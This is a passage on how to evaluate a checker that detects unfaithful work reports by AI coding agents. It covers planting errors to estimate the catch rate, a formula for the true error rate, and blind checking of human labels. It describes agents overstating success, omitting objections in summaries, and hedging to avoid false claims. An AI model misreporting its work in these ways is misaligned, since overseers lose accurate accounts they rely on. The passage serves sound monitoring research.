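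Studying misses through random samples takes a lot of reading. At FaithDetector's rate of 3.3%, people would have to read about 900 unflagged claims to find 30 unfaithful ones. Developers can reduce this work by planting errors. They take reports that people have confirmed, change one claim in some of them, and mix these with unaltered reports. If the checker catches 87 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 79% and 92%.

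The planted errors should cover all four categories, because a checker may be good at spotting a wrong count but poor at spotting overstated success. To plant an error in a debate summary, a developer could remove any mention of the one agent that objected. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* also proposes testing evaluators with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too hedged. The hedged report matters because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they can't replace the human sample.

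Once a developer knows the catch rate c and the false alarm rate f, the share of claims flagged, q, gives an estimate of how many are really unfaithful:

b = (q − f) / (c − f)

If a checker with FaithDetector's rates flags 10% of claims in a month, the developer can estimate that about 9% of claims are unfaithful and about 80% of the flags are correct. The estimate holds only while c and f stay the same, so the developer has to remeasure them after changing the checker's model or prompt, or when the agents start making different kinds of errors.

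The human labels need a blind check as well. In the FaithDetector study, two researchers independently sorted the admitted false claims into subtypes, with an average kappa of 0.757. For the 435 sampled reports, however, one researcher annotated and another verified those annotations with the first researcher's answers in view. The study gives no comparable figure for independent agreement on whether a claim is unfaithful.
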